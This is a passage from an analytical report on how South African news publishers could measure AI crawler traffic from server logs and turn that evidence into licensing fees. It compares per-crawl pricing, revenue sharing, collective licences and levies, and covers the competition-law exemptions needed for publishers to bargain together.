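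None of these measurements covers South African news sites separately. MyBroadband's *South Africa unique on the Internet in a surprising way* (2026) reported that bots made 34.5% of the country's web requests in June, against 57.3% worldwide. Cloudflare's country figures probably describe where requests come from, so a crawler that reads the Eastern Cape weekly from an American data centre would count towards the United States. The lower South African figure therefore may not mean that bots make a smaller share of requests to local publishers' sites.

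### Errors in both directions

A ratio can be wrong because the publisher has miscounted the crawlers, the readers, or both.

| Source of error | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|
| Other programs use an AI crawler's name | Too high |
| AI crawlers do not identify themselves | Too low |
| A cache answers crawlers before they reach the site's server | Usually too low |
| AI companies buy copies from third parties | Too low |
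| Readers arrive without a recorded source | Too high |
| Readers share a link that still carries ChatGPT's tag | Too low |

False names are probably a small problem for a publisher that checks addresses. DataDome found 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's training crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User's. Together they equal about 0.3% of the 7.9 billion AI-agent requests that DataDome recorded in January and February 2026. On Newswire, 184 of the 2,557 requests under the name Claude-User came from outside Anthropic's network. Leaving them out would lower Anthropic's ratio from 549 to 512.

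Hidden crawlers are a much bigger problem. Some use the name of an ordinary browser, so a search for AI crawlers will miss them. Frederick Jahn of Centinel Analytica estimates that hidden crawlers account for about a quarter of traffic to major news brands, and crawlers that identify themselves for another 20% to 30%. He told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that it is nearly impossible to connect a hidden crawler to a particular AI company. His company sells protection against hidden crawlers, so his estimate may be high. But if it is roughly right, a log search could miss nearly half of the automated visits to a large news site.

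Hidden crawlers can also distort the count of readers. Slides presented at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, include a log line from July 2026 in which a crawler identified itself as Chrome and listed Google as its referrer. The presenters attributed the crawler to the Chinese company Alibaba. A simple analysis would count its visit as a reader arriving from Google.

Fastly, a network company that sells protection against bots, found that 99% of bot traffic was "unwanted or unverifiable". Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, explains that this category includes bots that copy articles without permission. Publishers can identify some of these bots, so the figure doesn't show how many crawlers are hidden.

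VisibilityKit's *Seeing AI crawlers in Cloudflare* points out that when a crawler receives a cached copy of a page, the site's own server may not record the visit. A publisher can avoid this undercount by using the records of the delivery network that serves the copies. If it takes both crawler and reader counts from its own log, the log will be missing reader visits too, and the ratio between the two counts could be too high or too low. Readers tend to open the popular pages that a cache is most likely to hold, while crawlers also visit old pages.

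AI companies can also get articles without visiting the publisher's site, for example by buying them from brokers. One estimate in Tobitt's article puts this trade at $1 billion a year. TollBit (2026), which sells licensing tools to publishers, says advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 for 1,000 pages. The publisher's log might contain only one anonymous visit even if a broker sold the page to several AI companies. It would contain no visit if the broker had copied the article from another site that republished it.

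Counts of readers are wrong mainly because logs often don't show where a visit came from. Belson and Rhea say that links opened in Claude's app carry no referrer, and they believe the same is true of other companies' apps. They therefore warn that Cloudflare's ratios may be too high, by an unknown amount.

Clickport's *Why ChatGPT Traffic Shows as Direct in GA4 (2026)* (2026) describes a bug that removed both the referrer and the source tag from links in ChatGPT's answers for about a week in October 2026. The ChatGPT visits that Clickport could identify fell by 57%, while all recorded visits to the same sites fell by 17%. The tags returned after the repair, but most of the referrers didn't.

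Cloudflare's ratio depends on referrers, so OpenAI suddenly looked much worse. Its weekly ratio rose from 361 to 1,995 over that period, according to SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026). On SEOmator's website, which can recognise the tags, visits from ChatGPT rose by 48% between September and October. One website can't show what happened everywhere, but a publisher that cited the November ratio in a meeting with OpenAI would be relying on weak evidence.

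Server logs cannot distinguish clicks from Google's AI Overviews from clicks from ordinary search results, because the visitor arrives from Google either way. SearchPilot says the two also look identical in Google's analytics software. Publishers therefore have to trust the click figures that Google, the other party in the dispute, now provides in Search Console.

### What crawling costs

Logs measure server costs better than any other loss, because each line includes the size of the response. If every AI crawler request to Newswire had returned a page as large as the one in the invented line, the crawlers would have downloaded about 0.6 gigabytes in 11 days, a negligible amount for most hosting companies.

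Crawler traffic can be a real problem for larger sites. PPC Land reports that PatronView recorded about 117,000 requests a day from Amazon's crawler. At the same page size, that would be nearly 170 gigabytes a month from one company. Tempo, an Indonesian news company, had its hosting bill rise by about 20% when it let AI crawlers in. Halim (2026), in *AI crawlers eat the news and publishers pay for it*, adds that requests and data volume had risen by 20% to 30% while human visitors had dropped by as much as 40%. Halim heads research at Tempo and is campaigning for compensation, but a hosting bill is fairly easy to check.

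Download size accounts for only part of a crawler's cost. Kinsta's *The AI & bot traffic reality check* (2026) describes crawlers that get stuck requesting endless variations of the same address, or that bypass the cache, forcing the server to rebuild each page. Kinsta, a hosting company, sees these costs directly, but it also sells the hosting that busy sites need.

Much of this crawling is useless even to the AI companies. Cloudflare estimates that more than half of AI crawler traffic goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit, according to State of Digital Publishing's *SODP Dispatch* (2026). A publisher can fairly ask a company to stop these repeat visits or pay for them, but the payment would only reimburse hosting costs, which have little to do with what the journalism is worth.

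### From a log to a fee

A log line with a verified IP address and the status code 200 is good evidence that an AI company received a copy of the article. Together with a dated copy of robots.txt, it can also show that the company ignored a refusal. Digiday reported TollBit's findings that 30% of AI scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 bypassed robots.txt, and that 42% of scrapes by ChatGPT-User reached sites that had explicitly blocked it. For most of that quarter, until 9 December, OpenAI's documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the agents that robots.txt governed. Publishers that kept their logs from those months may therefore have a stronger complaint than those that start recording now.

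The same log entry could hurt a South African publisher in a copyright case. If the crawler's IP address belongs to a data centre in the United States, OpenAI can cite the entry as evidence that the copying took place there and that South Africa's Copyright Act therefore does not apply.

A server log also doesn't show what the company did with the copy. The company may have trained a model on the pump story, discarded it as a duplicate, or kept it without using it. Even if the article is in the training data, the company may have got it from somewhere else. A publisher would need the company's own records to find out, and so far publishers have little power to demand them.

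User-triggered fetches are better evidence of use, because somebody was waiting for an answer, but they are still a poor count of the answers. ChatGPT-User requested Newswire's tsunami warning page 424 times, about once every half hour, day and night. Newswire suspects that somebody had told ChatGPT to check the page on a schedule, in which case all 424 requests may represent one interested person.

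ChatGPT sent 18 readers to Newswire's interactive globe of the Ice Age, more than to any other page, yet the log recorded no AI requests for that page during the 11 days. The link must have come from an earlier crawl or a search index. A search crawler can fetch a page once for use in thousands of answers, and the publisher's log will show only that one request.

This makes the number of requests a bad basis for a fee. The IETF slides describe an experiment in which researchers set out to attract crawlers, and GPTBot made more than 150 million requests to their pages. A fee for each request would have paid the researchers a large sum for pages nobody wanted to read. A fee based on the ratio would be unstable. PPC Land reports that Anthropic's ratio was 286,930 to one in January 2025. That is about 590 times its level in November 2026, and the value of journalism to Anthropic can't have fallen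 nearly that much.

PPC Land also reports the objection that it is unfair to judge training crawlers by referrals, since they were never meant to send any. This is a valid criticism of the ratio and a good reason to count training separately, but it doesn't answer the publishers' complaint that training takes their work and gives them nothing.

Logs can't measure lost readers either, because they only record the people who came. If a resident reads ChatGPT's summary of the pump story and doesn't visit the site, the log shows only the fetch. A publisher also can't treat a ratio of 64 to one as 63 lost readers for each one it gained. Fetches of Newswire's sitemap don't replace visits by readers, and many people who ask a chatbot a question would never have looked for a newspaper article.

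Chatbots may also send publishers readers whom server logs can't trace to a chatbot. A person who sees a newspaper's name in an AI answer and types its address the next day is logged as a direct visitor. Researchers at Rutgers and the Wharton School found that publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. According to PPC Land, the researchers attributed this mainly to the publishers' names appearing less often in AI answers, rather than to lost clicks. An earlier version of the study put the loss at 23% of monthly visits for large publishers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect exists at all, the ratio understates what publishers get back.

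State of Digital Publishing describes the first benefit of crawler data as "evidence, not income", which seems right. A publisher that knows which articles ChatGPT opens most often can offer those to OpenAI first, but it still has to find out whether OpenAI would pay for them.

The commission's figure of one referral for every 128 chatbot visits compares referrals with people's visits to chatbots, and doesn't count crawling. If OpenAI crawled South African news twice as often, the crawl-to-referral ratio would double and the commission's figure would stay the same. The two figures therefore don't show that Newswire, at 64 to one, got a better deal than South African publishers did at 128 to one.

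## How a fee could be set and won

Server logs can help a publisher prove that an AI company copied its articles, but they don't show how much the company should pay. Publishers and regulators in other countries have tried several ways of setting a fee. South African publishers also have to get AI companies to negotiate, and so far they have had little success.

### Five ways to charge

| Way of charging | Who pays whom | What determines the amount | Example |
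|---|---|---|---|
| Lump-sum contract | An AI company pays one publisher | Negotiation | OpenAI and News Corp |
| Price per crawl | An AI company pays the site, usually through a middleman | The number of pages its crawlers fetch | Cloudflare and TollBit |
| Share of revenue | The company running an answer service pays the publishers whose work it used | Each publisher's share of the answer | ProRata |
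| Collective licence | An AI company pays an organisation, which pays its members | One negotiation for everybody | Denmark's publishers |
| Levy or fund | Technology companies pay into a fund | A law, or a deal with a regulator | Google in Canada |

A lump sum is the simplest fee to run because nobody has to count anything. The largest known deal, signed in May 2024, is between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and The Times of London. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker kept by a public relations firm, puts OpenAI's payment at more than $250 million over five years. AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) puts it at up to $250 million, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. The cash share is important because a publisher can't pay reporters with credits.

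Digiday reports that the Guardian made a similar trade with OpenAI in February 2025. OpenAI gets the paper's content and credits the Guardian in summaries and extracts, and the Guardian is allowed to build products with OpenAI's technology.

Lump sums give a newsroom predictable income, but both sides have to guess how useful the articles will be. If ChatGPT's use of the articles grows tenfold, the publisher may get nothing extra until the contract ends.

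### One cent a request

With a price per crawl, the AI company pays for each page it fetches. In Cloudflare's version, a crawler that requests the water pump story without offering to pay receives the status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. If the crawler's owner accepts the price, the crawler repeats the request and gets the page. Cloudflare then collects the money for the publisher.

Cloudflare was still testing this system in August 2025 and had no date for a wider release, according to Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They’ve Struggled to Block* (2025). Marc McCollum of Raptive, an advertising company that supports the idea, doubted that AI companies would be willing to pay.

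Newswire, the New Zealand site that published its crawler counts, logged 12,396 AI requests in 11 days. If it had charged one US cent per request, it would have earned $123.96, or about $4,100 over a year at the same rate. That is roughly R71,000 at the exchange rate implied by Google's R688-million package.

The income depends heavily on which requests the site charges for:

| Requests that Newswire charges for | Number in 11 days | Income in a year |
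|---|---|---|
| All AI requests | 12,396 | $4,100 |
| All except Apple's requests for feeds, sitemaps and similar files | About 9,750 | $3,200 |
| User-triggered fetches | 5,449 | $1,800 |
| Training crawls | 1,982 | $660 |

The one-cent price is an assumption, but scraping companies' prices give some idea of what buyers already pay for copies. The data seller Bright Data offers scraped news articles from $250 per 100,000, or a quarter of a cent each, according to AdNews. TollBit says advanced scraping services charge up to 2.25 cents a page. At those prices, Newswire would earn about $1,000 to $9,300 a year.

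Even the lower estimate may be too high, because AI companies would crawl less if they had to pay. They would probably start by cutting repeat visits to pages that haven't changed, which Cloudflare thinks make up more than half of AI crawling. Crawlers that hide their identity would pay nothing.

The calculation also leaves out how the AI company uses each page. Newswire's frequently checked tsunami warning page would earn about $140 a year, while an investigation that a search crawler fetched once would earn one cent, no matter how many answers used it.

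Charging for crawls can create legal risks too. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that a site selling access has to consider copyright and privacy law.

### Paying for answers

A fee can be set as a share of revenue, which ties it to the use of an article. ProRata, a company that makes an AI search box for publishers' websites, places advertisements in the answers. It pays half the revenue to the publishers whose work it used, divided according to how much each contributed.

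For example, suppose an advertisement beside an answer about the water pump earns R1. Publishers share 50 cents of that. If ProRata's system attributes 60% of the answer to the Eastern Cape weekly, the paper gets 30 cents, even if the resident asked the question on another newspaper's site.

ProRata has agreements covering almost 1,500 publications, and over 150 titles carry its search box, according to the Reuters Institute. Digiday reports that members of the News/Media Alliance have been able to opt in since March 2025. Paying publishers a share seems fairer than counting requests, but they have to trust ProRata's calculation. The income also depends on how many people use ProRata's search box, and the arrangement doesn't make OpenAI pay.

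Another way to value chatbots' answers is to estimate how many readers publishers lose to them. An AI company would want to subtract from any fee the value of the visits its chatbot sends to publishers. Chatbots sent nearly two million visits to South African news sites in five months of 2025, which were worth about R1.3 million at Google's valuation of about R0.64 a click.

That sum leaves out the visits publishers lost, the cost of serving crawlers, and any value the articles added to the chatbots. It also relies on Google's valuation. Using the commission's lower estimate of the value of referrals, about 37 cents a click, would reduce the R1.3 million to about R730,000.

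Nobody knows how many visits publishers lost to chatbots. Chatbots sent publishers one reader for every 128 visits the chatbots received, so publishers lost more readers than they gained if more than one chatbot visit in 128 replaced a visit to a South African news site.

If one in 20 did, publishers would have lost 12.8 million visits worth R8.2 million, for a net loss of R6.9 million in five months, or about R31,000 for each of the 222 sites. A fee that only made up for lost clicks would be modest even on this fairly pessimistic assumption. Publishers have more to gain from a fee based on what their journalism is worth to the AI company, though that is much harder to measure.

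### Licences and funds for a whole industry

A collective licence covers many publishers at once. It saves an AI company from negotiating with thousands of websites and gives a small newspaper access to a deal it could not negotiate alone.

The RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, plans to license all its members' content to AI companies worldwide for a single price. Members would be able to withdraw particular articles or refuse particular companies. The collective has about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian and the Associated Press. The Reuters Institute reported in 2026 that the licence was not yet active.

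Denmark is a better test, because almost its entire news industry, including the public broadcaster, has negotiated through one organisation, the DPCMO, since 2021. The DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Microsoft's Bing and three smaller search engines for the extracts in search results, though it still disagrees with Google about the final price. It also licensed its members' work to ProRata for a Danish chatbot.

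The DPCMO has not reached a deal with most of the big AI companies. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, says OpenAI and Google do not dispute that they trained on Danish articles but refuse to pay. The organisation announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026.

A regulator or government can raise money through a levy or fund without proving that a company used any particular article. The commission proposed, then abandoned, a levy of 5% to 10% on search, social media and AI companies. If the levy had applied to their South African revenue, it would have raised R50 million to R100 million for every R1 billion.

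Canada passed a law in 2023 that requires the largest platforms to negotiate with news businesses. The CRTC (2024), the country's communications regulator, exempted Google in October 2024 in return for payments of C$100 million a year to news organisations. Like much of Google's South African package, this money is for news on its existing services, not an AI licence.

A fund needs a rule about who qualifies. Markovitz notes that several of the commission's 2025 remedies, including News Showcase, are open only to members of the Press Council or its broadcasting equivalent. That excludes websites that merely copy other people's reporting, but he warns that the commission gave these two bodies no money from the platforms to do this work. The rules should also specify whether payment gives the AI company permission to use the articles. Otherwise publishers could sell a licence without meaning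 to, or a company could pay and still face lawsuits.

### Who gets a contract

No South African publisher is publicly known to have licensed its journalism to an AI company. A small deal could have escaped notice, since companies often keep their terms secret.

The MSN contracts that Mthethwa reported and Google's News Showcase payments are easy to mistake for AI licences, but both are for displaying stories.

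AI companies have mostly licensed content from large publishers. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian publisher Man of Many, told AdNews that AI companies had committed roughly $3 billion to about 50 deals since 2023, mostly with a few dozen global brands. Madhav Chinnappa, a media consultant who spent over a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher.

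This makes commercial sense because a contract with News Corp gives OpenAI several famous titles and a huge English-language archive for one set of legal fees. It also removes the risk of a lawsuit from a company that could easily afford one. The Eastern Cape weekly has a much smaller archive and little money for lawyers, so negotiating with it might cost OpenAI more than the licence itself.

An AI company would lose little by going without any one South African title. It can get major national stories from international news agencies or from a rival paper that reports the same facts. The stories that are hardest to replace are often the ones least in demand. A local weekly may be the only source on a village water pump, but few people outside the district will ask about it.

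Losing all South African news would be more serious. People in the country visited the popular chatbots about 51 million times a month in early 2025. Without local journalism, the chatbots' answers about a municipality would depend more on its own press statements and on social media. Text from isiZulu or Sesotho publishers is also useful for training, because so little other text is available in those languages.

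### Whether blocking makes a refusal credible

A publisher's refusal puts pressure on an AI company only if the publisher can afford to keep refusing and the company can't easily get the articles elsewhere.

South African publishers can refuse chatbots without losing much. At Google's valuation, visits from chatbots were worth about R256,000 a month to all 222 sites together, less than a hundredth of what Google's clicks were worth. Davis describes publishers' fear of losing visibility online if they keep AI companies out. That fear is well founded for search but much less so for ChatGPT.

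It is harder to stop an AI company from getting the articles elsewhere. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and hidden ones may also get past a filtering service. Purcell points out that AI companies have already copied publishers' archives and "you can't un-scrape it". Blocking is therefore most useful for new reporting.

Danish publishers have stayed united and still have no contract with OpenAI, which suggests that unity alone may not be enough to force a deal. South Africa has more people than Denmark, but much of its journalism is in English, so it is easier to replace. Its publishers will probably also need a legal threat from a court or regulator.

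### Whether publishers may bargain together

The Press Council's *Competition Commission findings exciting, proactive* explains that media companies would ordinarily be colluding if they negotiated as a group. South African competition law restricts agreements between rivals, including on price. An agreement among rival papers to block OpenAI until it pays could raise the same problem, though each paper is free to block it independently.

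Publishers can apply to the commission for an exemption from this, or the trade minister can issue a block exemption, which covers a whole category of agreements.

The commission recommended a block exemption in November 2025. According to Bizcommunity's *MDPMI report released with remedies*, it would cover bargaining over AI content licences, publishers' earnings on platforms and advertising technology prices. Community papers could also sell advertising together. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the minister, Parks Tau, had issued the exemption. The Daily Dispatch reported on 23 November that the commission, in defending the X settlement, still described collective bargaining as something for the future.

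One of Tau's other exemptions lets exporters market South African goods together and, where permitted, negotiate jointly with foreign buyers, according to SAnews' *Exporters urged to make use of Block Exemption for Promotion of Exports* (2026). It seems designed for physical goods, so although publishers might argue that selling a licence to a Californian company is also exporting, relying on the exemption without legal advice would be risky.

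Publishers could apply for their own exemption instead of waiting for Tau. Pinsent Masons' *South African Society of Physiotherapy awarded exemption to Competition Act* explains that an applicant has to show that its agreement contributes to certain objectives, such as making small or black-owned businesses more competitive ("historically disadvantaged persons" is the legal term) or supporting an industry that the minister has designated. Community and vernacular papers could make a good case on the first objective.

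The commission has ruled both ways on collective bargaining. It let physiotherapists buy supplies together but refused to let them bargain together over fees, because patients might have paid more. In November 2026, however, two bodies representing actors and their managers won a five-year exemption to negotiate minimum rates and fair contract terms (Selisho, 2026, *Minimum rates for SA actors*).

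Publishers are probably more like the actors. They would be bargaining with a few very large buyers, and a licence fee for South African news is unlikely to raise the price of ChatGPT noticeably. The commission has also said it wants publishers to be able to bargain together.

An exemption makes joint bargaining legal, but Tech Policy Press warns that it can't correct the imbalance of power by itself. Australia offers some evidence for both points. ACCC's *Country Press Australia can collectively bargain with Google and Facebook* reports that the country's competition authority let 81 small publishers negotiate together for ten years. Within months, they reached a three-year deal in principle with Facebook. But Australia had just passed a law that could force platforms into arbitration, which gave Facebook a good reason to settle. In 2024, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not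 renew its Australian news deals.

### Two British plans

British publishers are trying two different approaches. One is the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR), whose founders include the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian. It is developing shared technical standards and a licensing framework, but it doesn't sell licences for its members, who remain free to make their own deals.

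The other plan is to bill AI companies. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reported in June that 31 British websites had added "search-only contracts" to their terms and conditions. These contracts state that anyone who opens a page agrees not to copy and reuse it without permission, and they set a charge for breaches, typically £500 an article.

A publisher would question a chatbot to find evidence that it had used an article, then invoice the AI company. If the company didn't pay, the publisher could start a county court claim, which costs about £50. If the publisher won, it could send bailiffs to the company's British offices.

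| | SPUR | Search-only contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Create a market for licences | Charge for unauthorised use |
| Price | Left to each publisher | Typically £500 an article |
| Needs AI companies to cooperate | Yes | No, but a court has to agree |
| Main weakness | AI companies can decline to buy | The contract may not be binding |

The billing plan is attractive for small publishers because they can start without waiting for anyone. It might also avoid some problems with South African copyright law, since a contract claim depends less on where the copying took place.

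A court may well decide that a company doesn't accept a contract just because its crawler opens a page. Meta and X lost American cases against Bright Data in 2024 after relying partly on their website terms. A chatbot's answer is also weak evidence that the company used a publisher's site, since the same facts may have come from another one. And a £500 fee is more than 200,000 times what Bright Data charges for an article, so a judge might see it as a punishment instead of a price.

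South African publishers would find the plan harder to copy, because companies can't bring claims in the country's small claims courts. A newspaper company would have to use a more expensive court. Publishers could more easily adopt SPUR's standards, which they could do without agreeing on prices.

Pressure from the regulator may be more effective than either plan. In July 2026 the CMA told a House of Lords committee that it would monitor what publishers earn under its order on Google's AI features. If publishers still don't get a fair exchange, it may work on rules about payment.

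### Doubts about licensing income

Purcell thinks anyone who expects AI licensing to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves". He estimates that a mid-sized independent publisher would get low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year at best, and says the AI companies aren't calling. At Bright Data's price, Man of Many's archive of more than 10,000 articles is worth about $25, although it cost millions to produce.

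The $25 figure is a little misleading because Bright Data's price reflects the cost of copying an article but not of paying the journalist who wrote it. The courts that ruled for Bright Data against Meta and X didn't decide whether copying news articles infringes copyright. A licence also gives an AI company legal certainty and reliable access to today's reporting, which a cheap scraped archive does not.

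Purcell is still convincing on the broader point that AI companies won't pay much for something they can get almost free, unless they expect to lose in court. His company licenses its work for a share of ProRata's revenue, so he evidently thinks some licensing is worthwhile. For a paper with four staff, even R71,000 a year would help with the bills, though it wouldn't cover a reporter's salary.

A second concern is that the money would go to the largest groups, as it mostly has so far. Several ways of charging would make this worse. A price per crawl favours sites with many pages, and a share of revenue favours titles that chatbots already cite often. Publishers could reduce the problem by reserving part of a collective fee for small papers. Google's package similarly gives R152 million of its R688 million to small and community media.

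The large groups may not want to share, because a company such as Arena Holdings might get more by negotiating alone, particularly if OpenAI wants only one South African partner. Small publishers could then form their own group, as the Australian regional papers did, but they would have less to sell.

The most serious objection is that AI companies might respond to a fee by dropping local news. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 instead of paying for it under a new law. Google warned that the commission's original proposals would restrict South Africans' access to information.

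Publishers would lose little money if chatbots stopped using their articles, since chatbots send them so few readers. The public could lose more, because a resident who asked ChatGPT about the water pump might get only the municipality's version of events.

The risk that a fee leads OpenAI to drop publishers' articles from its answers depends partly on how the fee works. If OpenAI pays for each article, it can save money by using fewer, and it would probably drop obscure local ones first. A lump sum or a levy on revenue costs the same however many articles it uses, so publishers that want to stay in the answers may do better with one of those, even though charging for each use seems fairer.
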